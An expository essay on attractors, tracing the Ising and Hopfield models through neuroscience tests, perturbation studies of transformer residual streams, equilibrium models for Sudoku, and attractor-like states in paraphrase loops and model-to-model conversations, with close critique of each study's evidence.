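The mathematics of magnets helped researchers model neurons, even though neurons aren't spins. One explanation comes from *Magnets, spins, and neurons* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2014), which describes the Ising model as a model template, a general idea that comes with its own equations and methods of calculation. The idea here is cooperative behaviour, in which interactions between simple parts produce order in the whole.

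The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a few templates turn up throughout science because scientists can compute with them. Knuuttila and Loettgers think this leaves out the ideas behind the templates. Ernst Ising solved the one-dimensional version of the model in the 1920s, found no phase transition and wrongly concluded that the same was true in higher dimensions. Lars Onsager showed in the 1940s that the two-dimensional version has one. Physicists developed many of the methods for solving the model while working on it, so ease of calculation can't fully explain why they kept using it.

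*Magnetized Memories* discusses Humphreys' view that scientists often don't need an analogy to apply a template, because they can check directly whether its assumptions hold in the new system. The paper replies that without an analogy it is hard to explain why anyone would try that template. Both points seem right, but they concern different stages of the work. Seeing neurons as a cooperative system gave Hopfield a reason to try the equations, and the energy guarantee then held because he gave his units symmetric weights. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews uses of the template for cell differentiation and molecular self-assembly, and each use requires checking the assumptions again.

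### How neuroscientists test for attractors

Real synapses aren't symmetric, and neuroscientists rarely know all the connections in a circuit, so they have to look for attractors in recordings of its activity. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) describes what those recordings should show. The activity should stay near a small set of states with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, and it should return there quickly after a disturbance. The set should also stay the same over time and across conditions, including during sleep and when no input could be selecting the states.

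Low dimension and return after a disturbance are necessary for an attractor network, but they aren't enough. A group of 1,000 unconnected neurons that all receive the same signal from another part of the brain would pass both tests without having an attractor. Their activity has only one dimension because it follows one signal, and that signal soon overwrites any disturbance. Without the signal, their activity would die away, whereas an attractor network would hold its state through its own connections. Khona and Fiete therefore treat persistence of the same states across conditions as the essential test.

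Head-direction cells pass this test. Each cell fires most when the animal faces a particular direction, so together they work like a compass. In the standard model, the cells form a ring in which neighbours excite each other and distant cells inhibit each other, so a bump of activity is stable at any position on the ring. In rodents the circuit has several thousand neurons, but recordings show that its states form a one-dimensional ring. Activity that strays from the ring returns to it, and the same ring appears during REM sleep, when the animal isn't looking at any landmarks. In fruit flies the cells are physically arranged in a ring, and researchers have traced their wiring, which matches a proposed model.

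Models of the circuit that holds the eyes in position predict that it remembers this position through feedback between neurons. When researchers weakened the feedback with drugs that block synapses, the memory leaked away faster, which supports the models.

Hopfield's kind of attractor, with many separate memories, has less support. In one part of the mouse brain, activity moves towards one of two states while the animal waits to respond to a cue. When researchers disturb this activity, it either recovers or jumps to the other state, and after a jump the mouse makes the wrong choice. This is good evidence for two basins. For circuits with many discrete states, Khona and Fiete think attractors are likely but say the quantitative tests still have to be done.

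The 1,000-neuron example matters for transformers because their layers also pass signals in only one direction. If a disturbance fades in later layers, other tokens may have supplied the correct information again.

### Attention as one update step

Hopfield networks have a closer link to transformers than this comparison suggests. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, worked with a modern Hopfield network, a later version that can store far more patterns. Its state s and its stored patterns xᵢ are vectors of ordinary numbers, and its energy is

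E = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·s) + ½ s·s + constant.

The dot products measure how well the state matches each pattern, and β sets how strongly the best match dominates. Each update replaces the state with a weighted average of the patterns:

s → Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, with p = softmax(β xᵢ·s).

In attention, a token's query vector corresponds to the state, and the key vectors of the tokens it attends to correspond to the stored patterns. If β is 1 divided by the square root of the key dimension, the softmax weights are the same in both formulas. Attention then uses these weights to average a separate set of vectors, the values, whereas the Hopfield update averages the stored patterns. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) limits the exact match to a single attention head whose query, key and value projection matrices leave the vectors unchanged.

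The rule x → tanh(2x) is a small example of such a network. If we store the numbers +1 and −1 and set β to 2, the weighted average is exactly tanh(2x). Starting from 0.1, repeated updates take the state to 0.957 and lower the energy from 0.50 to 0.34, with the constant chosen as in the proof. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that under repeated updates the energy converges to its value at a stationary point, which may be a minimum or a saddle point.

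A transformer layer performs only one update, which moves the state in our example from 0.1 to 0.197. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is enough if the patterns are well separated relative to β and the state starts close enough to one of them. With β at 20, a single update moves the state from 0.1 to 0.964. But we would have to measure whether a trained model's keys and queries meet this condition.

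The convergence proof also assumes that each result becomes the next state under the same rule. Learned value matrices can break this assumption. If the value matrix multiplies the result by 0.25, the rule becomes x → 0.25 tanh(2x). A state at 0.957 moves to 0.24, then to 0.11 and on towards 0, while the energy rises from 0.34 back towards 0.50. Adding the result to the old state, as the residual stream does, gives x → x + tanh(2x), and every state except 0 grows without limit. Real transformers rescale their vectors and have MLPs between attention steps, but the proof doesn't cover those operations either.

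Each layer also has its own query and key matrices, and the tokens' vectors have changed by the time they reach it, so the stored patterns and the energy function differ from one layer to the next. Suppose one layer has a β of 2 and the next has a β of 0.5. The step from 0.1 to 0.197 lowers the first layer's energy but raises the second layer's energy, which has its only minimum at 0.

Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, calls the transformer "closely related to a modified Hopfield network". This relation has helped researchers design new models. For example, *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats attention as a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network and builds a new attention layer from the general version. But the relation doesn't show that an ordinary transformer has attractors.

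## Attractors across the layers of a transformer

Researchers have looked for attractors in trained transformers in two ways. Some check whether residual stream vectors for different inputs become more alike from layer to layer. Others perturb the stream partway through a run and track the displacement through later layers. Only the second method can distinguish an attractor from a cluster, a group of points closer to one another than to other points. Suppose one coordinate of a vector holds a question's topic, another holds its wording, and a layer sets the wording coordinate to zero. All questions on the same topic then land on the same point. But if we change the topic coordinate slightly, the layer preserves the change, so the vector does not return to that point.

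An ordinary transformer has too few layers to show long-run behaviour, but we can displace the residual stream at one layer and measure whether the displacement is smaller at a later one. The undisturbed stream also changes between the two layers, so "return" here means rejoining the path the stream would have taken.

The result can depend on how we measure the displacement, because the residual stream usually grows longer as layers add to it. If a vector of length 20 is pushed sideways by 10, it turns by about 27°. If the next layers then add 80 units along the original direction, with or without the push, the two vectors are still 10 apart, but the angle between them has fallen to about 6°. The angle has shrunk although no layer has corrected the push, so a smaller angle alone doesn't show that anything pulls the stream back. The angle may still be the better guide to the push's effect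 on later layers, since transformers normalise the length of a vector before attention and the MLP use it.

### Measuring whether differences shrink or grow

In a layer that adds f(x) to its input, the Jacobian test for a fixed point uses 1 + μ instead of μ, where μ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of f at that point. Each application of the layer multiplies a small displacement along the corresponding eigenvector by 1 + μ, so the displacement shrinks if 1 + μ is below 1 in absolute value. It halves when μ is −0.5 and grows by half when μ is 0.5. If displacements shrink in some directions and grow in others, the point is a saddle.

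This test assumes that the same layer runs repeatedly. Two different layers can each pass it and still stretch a displacement when they run in sequence. Suppose layer A halves both coordinates of a displacement and then adds four times the old second coordinate to the first. Layer B also halves both, but adds four times the old first coordinate to the second. Either layer, run repeatedly on its own, would shrink every displacement toward zero, because all of its eigenvalues are 0.5. But B followed by A turns a displacement of (1, 0) into (0.5, 4) and then into (16.25, 2).

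The finite-time Lyapunov exponent avoids this problem by multiplying the Jacobians along the actual run. In the form that Farid gives, its value over K steps is

Λ = (1/K) log σₘₐₓ(Jₖ ⋯ J₂J₁),

where J₁ to Jₖ are the Jacobians of the K steps in order, and σₘₐₓ is the largest factor by which the steps together stretch any small displacement. A positive exponent means that at least one small difference grows, and a negative one means that they all shrink. For layer B followed by layer A the factor is about 16.5 and the exponent about 1.4.

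The exponent can be positive for several steps on the way to an attractor. Under the rule x → tanh(2x), the starting state 0.1 lies in the basin of the attractor at 0.957. A small difference at 0.1 grows 3.3 times in the first two steps, which gives an exponent of 0.6. After four steps it is still 2.1 times its original size. The fifth step reduces it to about half its original size, and the exponent falls to −0.13. A positive exponent over six or twelve layers is therefore weaker evidence against an attractor than one over a long run.

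The exponent can also show where basins meet. For the tanh rule, it stays at 0.69 however long the run lasts if the run starts at 0, the border between the two basins. For runs that start away from the border, it eventually becomes negative, so a plot of the exponent against the starting state has a ridge at 0. Farid describes a 2023 study in which Storm and colleagues found such ridges separating the classes in the input space of fully connected classifiers, and lists the ridges as a measured counterpart of basins of attraction. That reading seems generous, because any network whose output changes quickly between two classes will have a ridge there. For example, a single layer that computes tanh(50x) has a ridge at 0, although it is applied only once.

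### Evidence for a pull

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) made the most direct search for a return in *Transformer Dynamics*, applying methods from neuroscience to Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 text samples, once before attention and once before the MLP in each layer. This gave 64 states per sample, each with 4,096 numbers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to plot each run as a path in a few dimensions.

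To test whether the path was stable, Fernando and Guitchounts moved the stream to various points in this reduced space and followed it through the next 12 half-layers. After a push early in the model, at layer 0 or layer 7, the stream moved back towards where it had been. After a push at a later layer, it also moved systematically, but not towards its original position. They describe the result as preliminary and leave open whether it comes from the architecture or from training.

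A return in the reduced space shows only that the displacement shrank along the plotted directions. It could have grown along some of the thousands of others. If the push affected only the last token, the correct information may have come back from earlier tokens. Pushing every token at once and repeating the test on an untrained model would help to distinguish these explanations.

The longer version of the paper adds that individual units trace "unstable periodic orbits". That wouldn't strengthen the case for attractors, since states near an unstable orbit move away from it.

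*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) makes a bolder claim by treating the layers as contractions that draw all prompts about a concept towards a single "Attractor". For example, "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share almost no words, but in Llama 3.1 8B their vectors are nearly the same at layer 24. Chytas and Singh found similar groups for programming languages at layer 19 and for natural languages at layer 27. When they averaged the vectors for *The Lord of the Rings* and converted the average into vocabulary scores, the top tokens included "Tolkien" and "Auckland", a city in New Zealand, where the films were shot.

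The evidence for a contraction is that the vectors for prompts about one concept are much closer together at the chosen layer than at layer 0. Chytas and Singh fit this change with a simple map that multiplies a vector by a matrix M and adds a constant vector t. Repeating the map should carry the layer-0 vectors to their positions at the chosen layer. Chytas and Singh require M to shrink all distances, so the map has exactly one fixed point, which attracts every starting state. The fitted map would therefore have an attractor even if the transformer had none. A good fit shows that a contraction can reproduce where the vectors end up, but not that a vector would return if we pushed it at layer 12.

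The practical results don't depend on the idea of an attractor either. In one application, Chytas and Singh make a model refuse questions about particular fictional authors. They average the vectors of questions about an author and block an answer if its vector is similar enough to that average. The method would work equally well if we called the average a cluster centre. On the hardest version of their benchmark, the overlap between the model's replies and the answers it was supposed to forget fell from 97.7 to 19.5, while its general usefulness fell only from 62.7 to 61.3, which is a good result for a method that requires no training.

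The number of groups also depends on the data. English sentences formed two groups when Chytas and Singh combined two collections in different styles, and Python programs split into object-oriented and procedural groups. We would expect smaller groups inside larger ones if the vectors encode many properties of a text. Chytas and Singh take them as signs of a fractal attractor, but they would need to measure how the layers act on displaced vectors to distinguish the two explanations.

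### Evidence that differences grow

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, applied a version of the Jacobian test to four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They followed the direction of a token's vector and ignored its length. They assumed that the vectors of the tokens it attends to all point the same way, which reduces attention to multiplication by a fixed matrix. They searched for directions that attention and the MLP together would leave almost unchanged. Because they treated the change as continuous motion, such a direction attracts nearby directions if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part.

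Of 111 candidate directions, 91 were saddles, 11 repelled their neighbours and 9 attracted them. Another count in the paper has 140 candidates, with 116 saddles, 16 repelling and 8 attracting. More than four in five were saddles in both counts. With the MLP left out, 15 of 100 candidates were attracting, so the MLP seems to make attracting directions rarer.

These counts are hard to reconcile with a typical layer pulling the stream towards a few stable directions, but they don't rule out attraction. The update leaves the candidates only approximately unchanged, and Mudarisov and colleagues warn that their labels don't establish stability. A saddle also needs only one direction along which states move away from it. GPT-2's vectors have 768 coordinates, so a saddle could still pull states in along hundreds of other directions. A stream that passes near such a point might reach the last layer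 before it moves away.

The same study compared the change in direction that attention alone would cause with the actual change. The average cosine between the two was 0.59 in GPT-2 and 0.37 in Llama-3-8B, or angles of about 54° and 68°. Attention therefore contributed to the change but was far from determining it. Attention often drew the directions of different tokens together, and in many cases the MLP spread them out again. Theories that predict token clustering usually describe attention alone, so they leave out this effect of the MLP.

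Farid measured the stretching itself, using training checkpoints from two small Pythia models. For each layer, Farid took the logarithm of the largest stretching factor and subtracted the part due to the growth of the whole stream. In the six-layer model, the average over layers rose from 0.75 before training to 2.32 at the end, which means the most sensitive direction went from growing about twice as fast as the stream to about 10 times as fast. In the twelve-layer model, the average rose from 0.59 to 2.17.

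The whole stack changed much less. Its exponent per layer, which here includes the growth of the stream, rose from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger one. Farid's explanation is that after training, the direction one layer stretches most is less often the direction the next layer stretches most. An exponent of 1.1 over six layers still means that some small difference grows more than 700-fold, so the stack as a whole is not a contraction. These results come from two small models, with eight prompts of 16 tokens each.

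In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) calculated the Jacobian of each part of trained transformers and found that attention and the MLP expand disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connection counteract the expansion. Normalisation is part of the architecture, so some of a transformer's resistance to disturbances may have little to do with what it has learned.

Growing differences exclude the simple picture in which each concept or answer has one point and the layers shrink all small differences around it. They are still compatible with a chaotic attractor, where states can approach a bounded set from outside and then separate from one another within it, as in Edward Lorenz's simple model of convection.

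The findings also conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different directions. Fernando and Guitchounts followed displacements along the few directions in which the stream varies most, while Farid measured the most sensitive of all directions. Early layers could correct a push in the first set of directions and amplify a push in another. The evidence so far supports only the claim that parts of the residual stream partly recover from some disturbances in the early layers of one model, which is much weaker than what "attractor" suggests.

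### One attention head in a six-layer transformer

Even a solid measurement of recovery would not show which parts of the model cause it. In *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) come closest to connecting the vocabulary of attractors with a component. They used the renormalisation group, a method from physics that averages out a system's small-scale details step by step to find which features remain. They treated each layer as one such step and attention as a disturbance to a network that has only MLPs. In this framework, attention is irrelevant if its effect fades and the network stays near its old fixed point, and relevant if its effect grows and the network ends up somewhere else.

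They trained six-layer networks with 64-number vectors to fill in missing tokens, using either one attention head per layer or MLPs only. The training sequences were artificial and had a vocabulary of 16 tokens. In some sequences, a token was informative only about others one or two positions away, and attention made no difference to the loss. In others, the influence reached further, and only the network with attention could use it. Its internal vectors also spread over about 25 dimensions, whereas those of the MLP-only network collapsed to about 2.

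Haggi-Mani and Rish predicted that the head in the first layer would matter most, because later layers receive vectors that have already lost much of their variation between positions. They tested this by switching off one head at a time and comparing the fifth layer with that of the MLP-only network, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent). The full transformer scored 0.32. Without the first head it scored 0.44, and switching off any other head changed the score by no more than 0.03. They conclude that the first head pushes the stream out of one basin and into another.

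The experiment ties a component to where the vectors end up, and the first head dominated as predicted. But a score of 0.44 is far from 1, so removing the head didn't return the network to the state of the MLP-only one. Haggi-Mani and Rish also acknowledge an ordinary explanation, that the first head has the most varied input. The score measures how similar two networks are and doesn't test whether either has an attractor.

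The evidence for a fixed point is that the vectors hardly change between some of the later layers. This is not enough to establish an attractor, because the rule x → x leaves every vector unchanged without drawing nearby vectors together. The measure of change also doesn't detect when a layer rotates every vector in the same way, so such a layer would appear to do nothing.

A separate experiment did test recovery, by disturbing the first token in 15 different ways and tracking the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed vectors. With long-range sequences, the angle faded over 1.3 to 6.8 layers in the transformer, depending on the disturbance, and over 1.8 to 2.3 layers in the MLP-only network. The researchers had predicted that disturbances would last longer in the transformer if they matched long-range patterns in the data. The correlation was only 0.44, and it was 0.55 in the MLP-only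 network, where they had expected all disturbances to last equally long. They kept only the cases where the angle fell roughly exponentially, so the results can't show how often disturbances grow. The angle may also have fallen partly because the residual stream vectors grew longer.

The ablation and the recovery test were separate, so this isn't yet a mechanistic use of "attractor" on the scale set out earlier. A combined test would switch off the first head and check whether disturbed states then recover more slowly or settle somewhere else, ideally after predicting the size of the change. For now, the result supports the more modest claim that the first head has a large effect on the later layers of a toy model.

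### Models that reuse the same layers

The difficulty with changing layers disappears in models that apply the same block many times. For a fixed input, such a model is an autonomous system, and we can run it for as long as we like. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, built models of this kind to solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Each step computes

zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ; x),

where x is the puzzle and z is an internal state that the model finally converts into an answer. The distance between f(z; x) and z, called the residual, measures how far the state still moves in one step and is zero at a fixed point.

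In the ideal version of the training problem, the state must be a fixed point that gives the correct answer, but the actual loss has no term for the residual. It rewards the correct answer and an accurate guess about whether the current answer is right. The training procedure indirectly encourages the state to settle. The model runs for a few steps, its weights are updated, and it continues from the state it had reached, so it must keep giving the right answer as the run goes on. Huang and colleagues also start each run from a random state and add a little noise at every step, so the same puzzle has to lead to the same answer along many different paths.

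The models run for at most 16 iterations in training. On a smaller set of Sudoku puzzles, accuracy rose from 84.3% after 16 iterations to 96.1% after 1,024. This is good evidence for something like an attractor, because a model that had only learned a fixed sequence of 16 iterations would not be expected to improve, or even keep its answer, over the next thousand. On the main Sudoku set, 64 iterations gave 93.0%, and combining 128 random starts raised this to 99.8%.

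Reusing the layers clearly helped, though attraction may not be the whole reason. An ordinary network with 42 different blocks solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but only 2.6% of new ones. Two blocks applied 21 times each solved 32.6% of new puzzles with about a twentieth of the parameters, and a network with fewer parameters has less room to memorise. But small size isn't enough by itself, since an ordinary network with only four layers solved 1.8% of new puzzles.

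A small residual shows that the state has nearly stopped moving. To say how close it is to a fixed point z*, we also need to know how strongly the block contracts. Suppose that within the basin each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, which is less than 1. Then

distance to z* ≤ residual / (1 − L).

If L is 0.9, a residual of 0.01 puts the state within 0.1 of the fixed point. If L is 0.99, the same residual puts it only within 1, because a state that approaches slowly takes small steps even while still far away.

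Whether the answer is right is a separate matter. The fixed point itself has to give the correct answer, and with some margin. Let γ be the smallest gap at the fixed point between the logit of a correct entry and its closest competitor, and let G be the most that any such gap can change per unit of distance. The answer is then certain to be correct if

residual < (1 − L)γ/G.

With L at 0.9, γ at 2 and G at 10, a residual below 0.02 is enough. If the fixed point contains a wrong digit, no residual is small enough, and further steps only bring the model closer to the wrong solution.

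Such spurious attractors do occur. Huang and colleagues ran a model from many random starts and chose the run with the smallest residual. Their original model was trained without random starts or noise, and for it this method could do worse than a majority vote among the runs, because some had converged to wrong solutions. After training with both, the method did as well as the vote or better. Training had changed which attractors the model had, so a small residual had become a useful sign of a correct answer.

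## Attractors in generated text and conversation

A language model that takes its own output as input applies the same weights at every step and can continue for thousands of steps. This removes two of the difficulties with attractors across layers, where the weights change from layer to layer and there are few layers. The growing context is still a problem, because a text that gets longer never returns to an earlier state. Some researchers keep only the latest output, so the state stays about the same size. Others keep the whole text but measure only part of it, such as the last reply.

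Researchers also have to decide when two texts count as close. Most use embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes so that texts with similar content or style get similar vectors. A text "returns" if its embedding moves back to a region it had left, so whether a text returns can depend on the embedding model.

### Repetition loops

In the simplest case, a model keeps repeating the same phrase. Kaplanski (2026) recounts in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* that researchers first treated such loops as a failure of the methods for choosing tokens and did not call them attractors.

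A model that reads only the last k tokens must eventually loop under greedy decoding. There are finitely many windows of k tokens, so one must eventually recur. The same window always leads to the same next token, so the text repeats from then on. But even a 20-token window has so many possible contents that the first repeat could come far beyond the end of any real text. The argument therefore can't explain loops that begin within a paragraph, which depend on what the model has learned.

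A loop is an attractor only if the text returns to it after a disturbance. For example, suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and chooses each token based only on the one before it. A leads to B, B leads to C, C leads back to B, and D leads to itself. Starting from A, the model writes B, C, B, C repeatedly. If we replace one of these tokens with A, the loop resumes at the next step. If we replace it with D, the model writes D forever. The loop's basin therefore contains A, B and C, and D has its own basin.

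In a real model, the equivalent test is to change a few words of a loop and see whether the old phrase comes back. Farid found that GPT-2's loops became harder to leave as they went on, which suggests that the phrase would often come back. Above zero temperature, random sampling can also end a loop, at a rate that depends on the logits.

### Paraphrasing the same text repeatedly

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) studies a loop that fits the textbook definitions better. A model paraphrases a text, then paraphrases the paraphrase, and so on. The state is the latest version, which stays roughly as long as the original. Because the instruction never changes, the system is autonomous apart from random sampling.

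The texts tended to settle into two-step cycles, in which each version resembled the one before last, even though there are many ways to say the same thing and the model could have kept producing new versions. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, report that Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to next-token prediction reinforcing its own choices.

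Kaplanski ran a similar paraphrase loop and gave a simple measure of such cycles:

score = (average distance between consecutive versions) − (average distance between versions two steps apart).

If consecutive versions are 0.10 apart and versions two steps apart are only 0.04 apart, the score is 0.06. A text that drifts steadily has a negative score, because two steps take it further than one.

The experiment covered 1,350 runs of 40 steps each with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, starting from 15 families of texts. Kaplanski also found two-step behaviour here, but texts on different topics did not end up in the same place. The model kept the meaning and made the wording more conventional. If these are attractors, there are many of them, and which one a run reaches depends on the starting text.

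Kaplanski also disturbed shorter versions of this loop halfway through. When an unrelated text replaced the latest paraphrase, 92% to 98% of runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run. This result is weak evidence about stability, because the loop had restarted from another text. A second version came closer to testing recovery. The model saw the unrelated text for one step, but only its own output carried over to the next. Most runs still ended in the same cluster as an undisturbed run, while 32% ended in a different one after an 80-token disturbance and 18% after a 200-token one, with 50 runs at each length.

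### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known claim about attractors in conversation comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. It describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between copies of the model. Copies with no task drift towards profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language. A sample transcript in the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* ends with "Namaste", praying-hands emojis and descriptions of silence.

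Accounts of how often this happens differ, partly because they count different things. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) states that the word "consciousness" appeared in 100% of trials and that virtually all of them ended in the bliss state. Ko and Geiping put the rate of progression from philosophy through mutual gratitude to symbols at more than 90%. The forum post gives a figure of about 100%.

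How often a word appears is weak evidence of convergence, because two copies of a model could mention consciousness in every conversation and still end up discussing anything from physics to poetry. Researchers need to compare how the conversations end, with a rule for deciding which endings count as the same.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) used such a rule in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. For each of seven models, they ran five 60-message dialogues between two copies of the model. Every dialogue opened with "Hello!" and a prompt that left the copies free to explore. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each 14-message window to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss.

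Four models, from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, reached these phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. The other three, Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly did not. The state is therefore not specific to one developer's training, and models stayed in it for 30 messages or more, as one would expect if it were an attractor.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the bliss state reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself, because models reach it from different starting points. That seems premature, since all the dialogues shared a greeting and a prompt, and the list of phases already ended with bliss. Conversations that open with a tax question or an argument would better test the size of the basin.

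The study also tested whether the bliss state predicts behaviour after the dialogue. Models generally answered harmful requests safely more often when the requests followed a dialogue, and the increase was larger if the dialogue had reached bliss. But the dialogues that reached bliss and those that didn't came largely from different models, so Lopez-Sola and colleagues are cautious about attributing the difference to the bliss state. For DeepSeek's model, harmful requests also succeeded less often after a dialogue about arithmetic.

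Ko and Geiping mention a proposed explanation in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. If every message made a tendency 10% stronger, 30 messages would multiply it by about 17. This could explain why a conversation leaves its starting point, but not why it settles, since growth alone never stops. In the tanh example, the state settles because the curve flattens, and a conversation would need something similar to limit the growth. Perhaps the growth stops when a message contains only emojis and silence, because there is nothing left to intensify.

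### Where debates between models end

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in conversations on set topics. Two copies of a model debated one of 20 topics, such as zoos or the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one assigned to support a position and the other to oppose it. They tested eight models, but ran Claude Opus for only 10 turns. They embedded each reply as a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that differences between topics wouldn't obscure differences between models. They treated the last reply as the conversation's endpoint.

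To measure whether a model's endpoints formed a region of their own, they compared them with those of the nearest other model:

basin score = (average squared distance between the two models' endpoints) / (average squared distance of the model's own endpoints from their centre).

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take scores above 1 to mean that a model's endpoints are separate from those of the nearest other model.

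However, this score can never fall below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points is the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Dividing by the first spread gives

basin score = 1 + (spread of the other model + squared distance between centres) / (spread of this model).

Suppose two models have the same endpoints, half at −1 and half at +1. Each has a spread of 1, and the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and the other's is 2, so identical sets of endpoints score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. For Nemotron, the published figures imply that its endpoints typically lie about 0.61 from their own centre, while Gemini Flash's centre is only about 0.34 from that same centre.

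Other checks give better evidence of separate regions. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares how close points are to their own group and to the nearest other group. Ko and Geiping calculated it for the endpoints in a two-dimensional projection and got 0.066 when they grouped them by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. Random relabelling almost never produced a score as high as 0.066. The model therefore affects where a debate ends, although the groups overlap heavily. The broad pattern also reappeared when Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds, gave the copies neutral roles or used a second embedding model.

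Reproducible endpoints don't require an attractor. A model with a habitual writing style would produce similar last messages even if the conversation had no effect on it. One of Kaplanski's baselines tests for this by generating every step from the opening text alone, without feeding earlier outputs back in. If the endpoints stay the same, the feedback didn't create them.

If debates on different topics were approaching a common region, we would also expect their points to move closer together over time. Between the first and last turns, the spread across topics fell by 13% to 40% for three models but grew for the other five. Ko and Geiping therefore describe the regions as broad rather than as single points.

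They also had different models debate each other, which is closer to a disturbance. On a scale from 0 (the model ended where it would with a copy of itself) to 1 (it ended where its partner would), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Some models are clearly easier to influence than others, but the partner kept influencing the conversation until the last turn, and an attractor is defined by what happens after a disturbance ends. Researchers could test for return by having a model debate a different partner for 10 turns and then continue with a copy of itself. If the conversation moved back to that model's usual region, the case for a basin would be much stronger.

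### Clusters that depend on the question

A researcher can also find clusters without running a loop. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, Bricknell gave 1,000 long conversations from an existing dataset to DeepSeek-V3. After each one, Bricknell used the same prompt to ask the model to describe the part of itself that was "most alive right now". Bricknell then embedded the answers, and several methods for choosing the number of clusters gave five.

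The answers seem to reflect the conversations that preceded them. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and Bricknell links these to a cluster of sensual answers. Another cluster contained answers in languages other than English. A simple classifier could predict the cluster from the conversation with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reader objected that much of the clustering came from the prompt and suggested trying a very different one, such as a request to describe the model's current processing state. If the clusters then disappeared, they would depend on the combination of conversation and question. Even if they survived, each conversation produced only one answer, so the experiment could not show answers settling into a cluster or returning to one, and Bricknell calls the clusters attractors only tentatively.

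Berg and colleagues used stronger controls. They told seven models to focus on focus itself and to feed output back into input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Depending on the model, they reported experience in 66% to 100% of 50 trials. In the control conditions, the models first wrote about the Roman Empire, generated ideas about consciousness or received no preparation. Six models then reported experience in at most 2% of trials, but Claude 4 Opus reported it in every trial where it received no preparation.

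The controls show that, in most of the models, the instruction itself made the difference. Berg and colleagues also found that descriptions from different models were more alike after this instruction than in the controls, and they call this convergence. But each trial consisted of one continuation and one question, so the feedback loop existed mainly in the wording of the prompt. Different models may give similar answers to the same unusual instruction without being drawn to a common state.

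### Disturbing a loop and checking it later

Kaplanski's main experiment disturbed some runs partway through and checked them later. In each run, gpt-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps, and each continuation was added to the context, which kept only the last 12,000 characters. At every step, Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters, reduced the vector to 10 numbers and assigned it to one of 12 clusters. At step 15, the disturbed runs received between 20 and 400 tokens from a late stage of another run, so the injected text resembled something the loop could have written. The experiment used 200 runs for each of eight injection sizes and 200 without an injection.

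Two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time because of random sampling alone. About a third of the disturbed runs would therefore end in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners even if the injection had no effect. The table shows four of the doses. "Moved and stayed" means the run changed cluster at the injection and was still in the new one at the end.

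| Injected tokens | Different final cluster from undisturbed run | Excess over random divergence | Moved and stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

With 50 injected tokens, only 7% of the runs moved to another cluster at the injection and stayed there. Most of the 51% in the first column of results is random divergence, so it doesn't mean that the injection pushed half of the runs into another basin. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster immediately. By the end, 32 of them were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had gone somewhere else. Only those 13 returned as we would expect if the old cluster were an attractor.

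The content of the injection also mattered. In a smaller pilot with 50 runs per condition, text from another run led to a different final cluster 54% of the time, compared with 24% for an off-topic paragraph and 18% for random words. The 0% rate listed for undisturbed runs can't be the baseline for random divergence and probably comes from comparing each run with itself.

Lasting escape also depended on how much history the loop kept. When Kaplanski repeated the experiment without the 12,000-character limit, the share of runs that moved and ended outside their original cluster rose from 36% to 53% at 400 tokens and reached 79% at 1,500 tokens. At 1,500 tokens, 51% moved and stayed under the stricter measure in the table.

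Kaplanski argues that the limited loop drifts back because the injected text drops out of its memory. This doesn't seem to fit the other figures in the paper. The model adds about 600 characters per step, or about 8,400 after the injection. An injection of 400 tokens, about 1,600 characters, should still be within the last 12,000 characters at the end. Most of the text the loop has lost by then is from before the injection. The experiment shows that the memory rule changes the result, but the reason is less clear.

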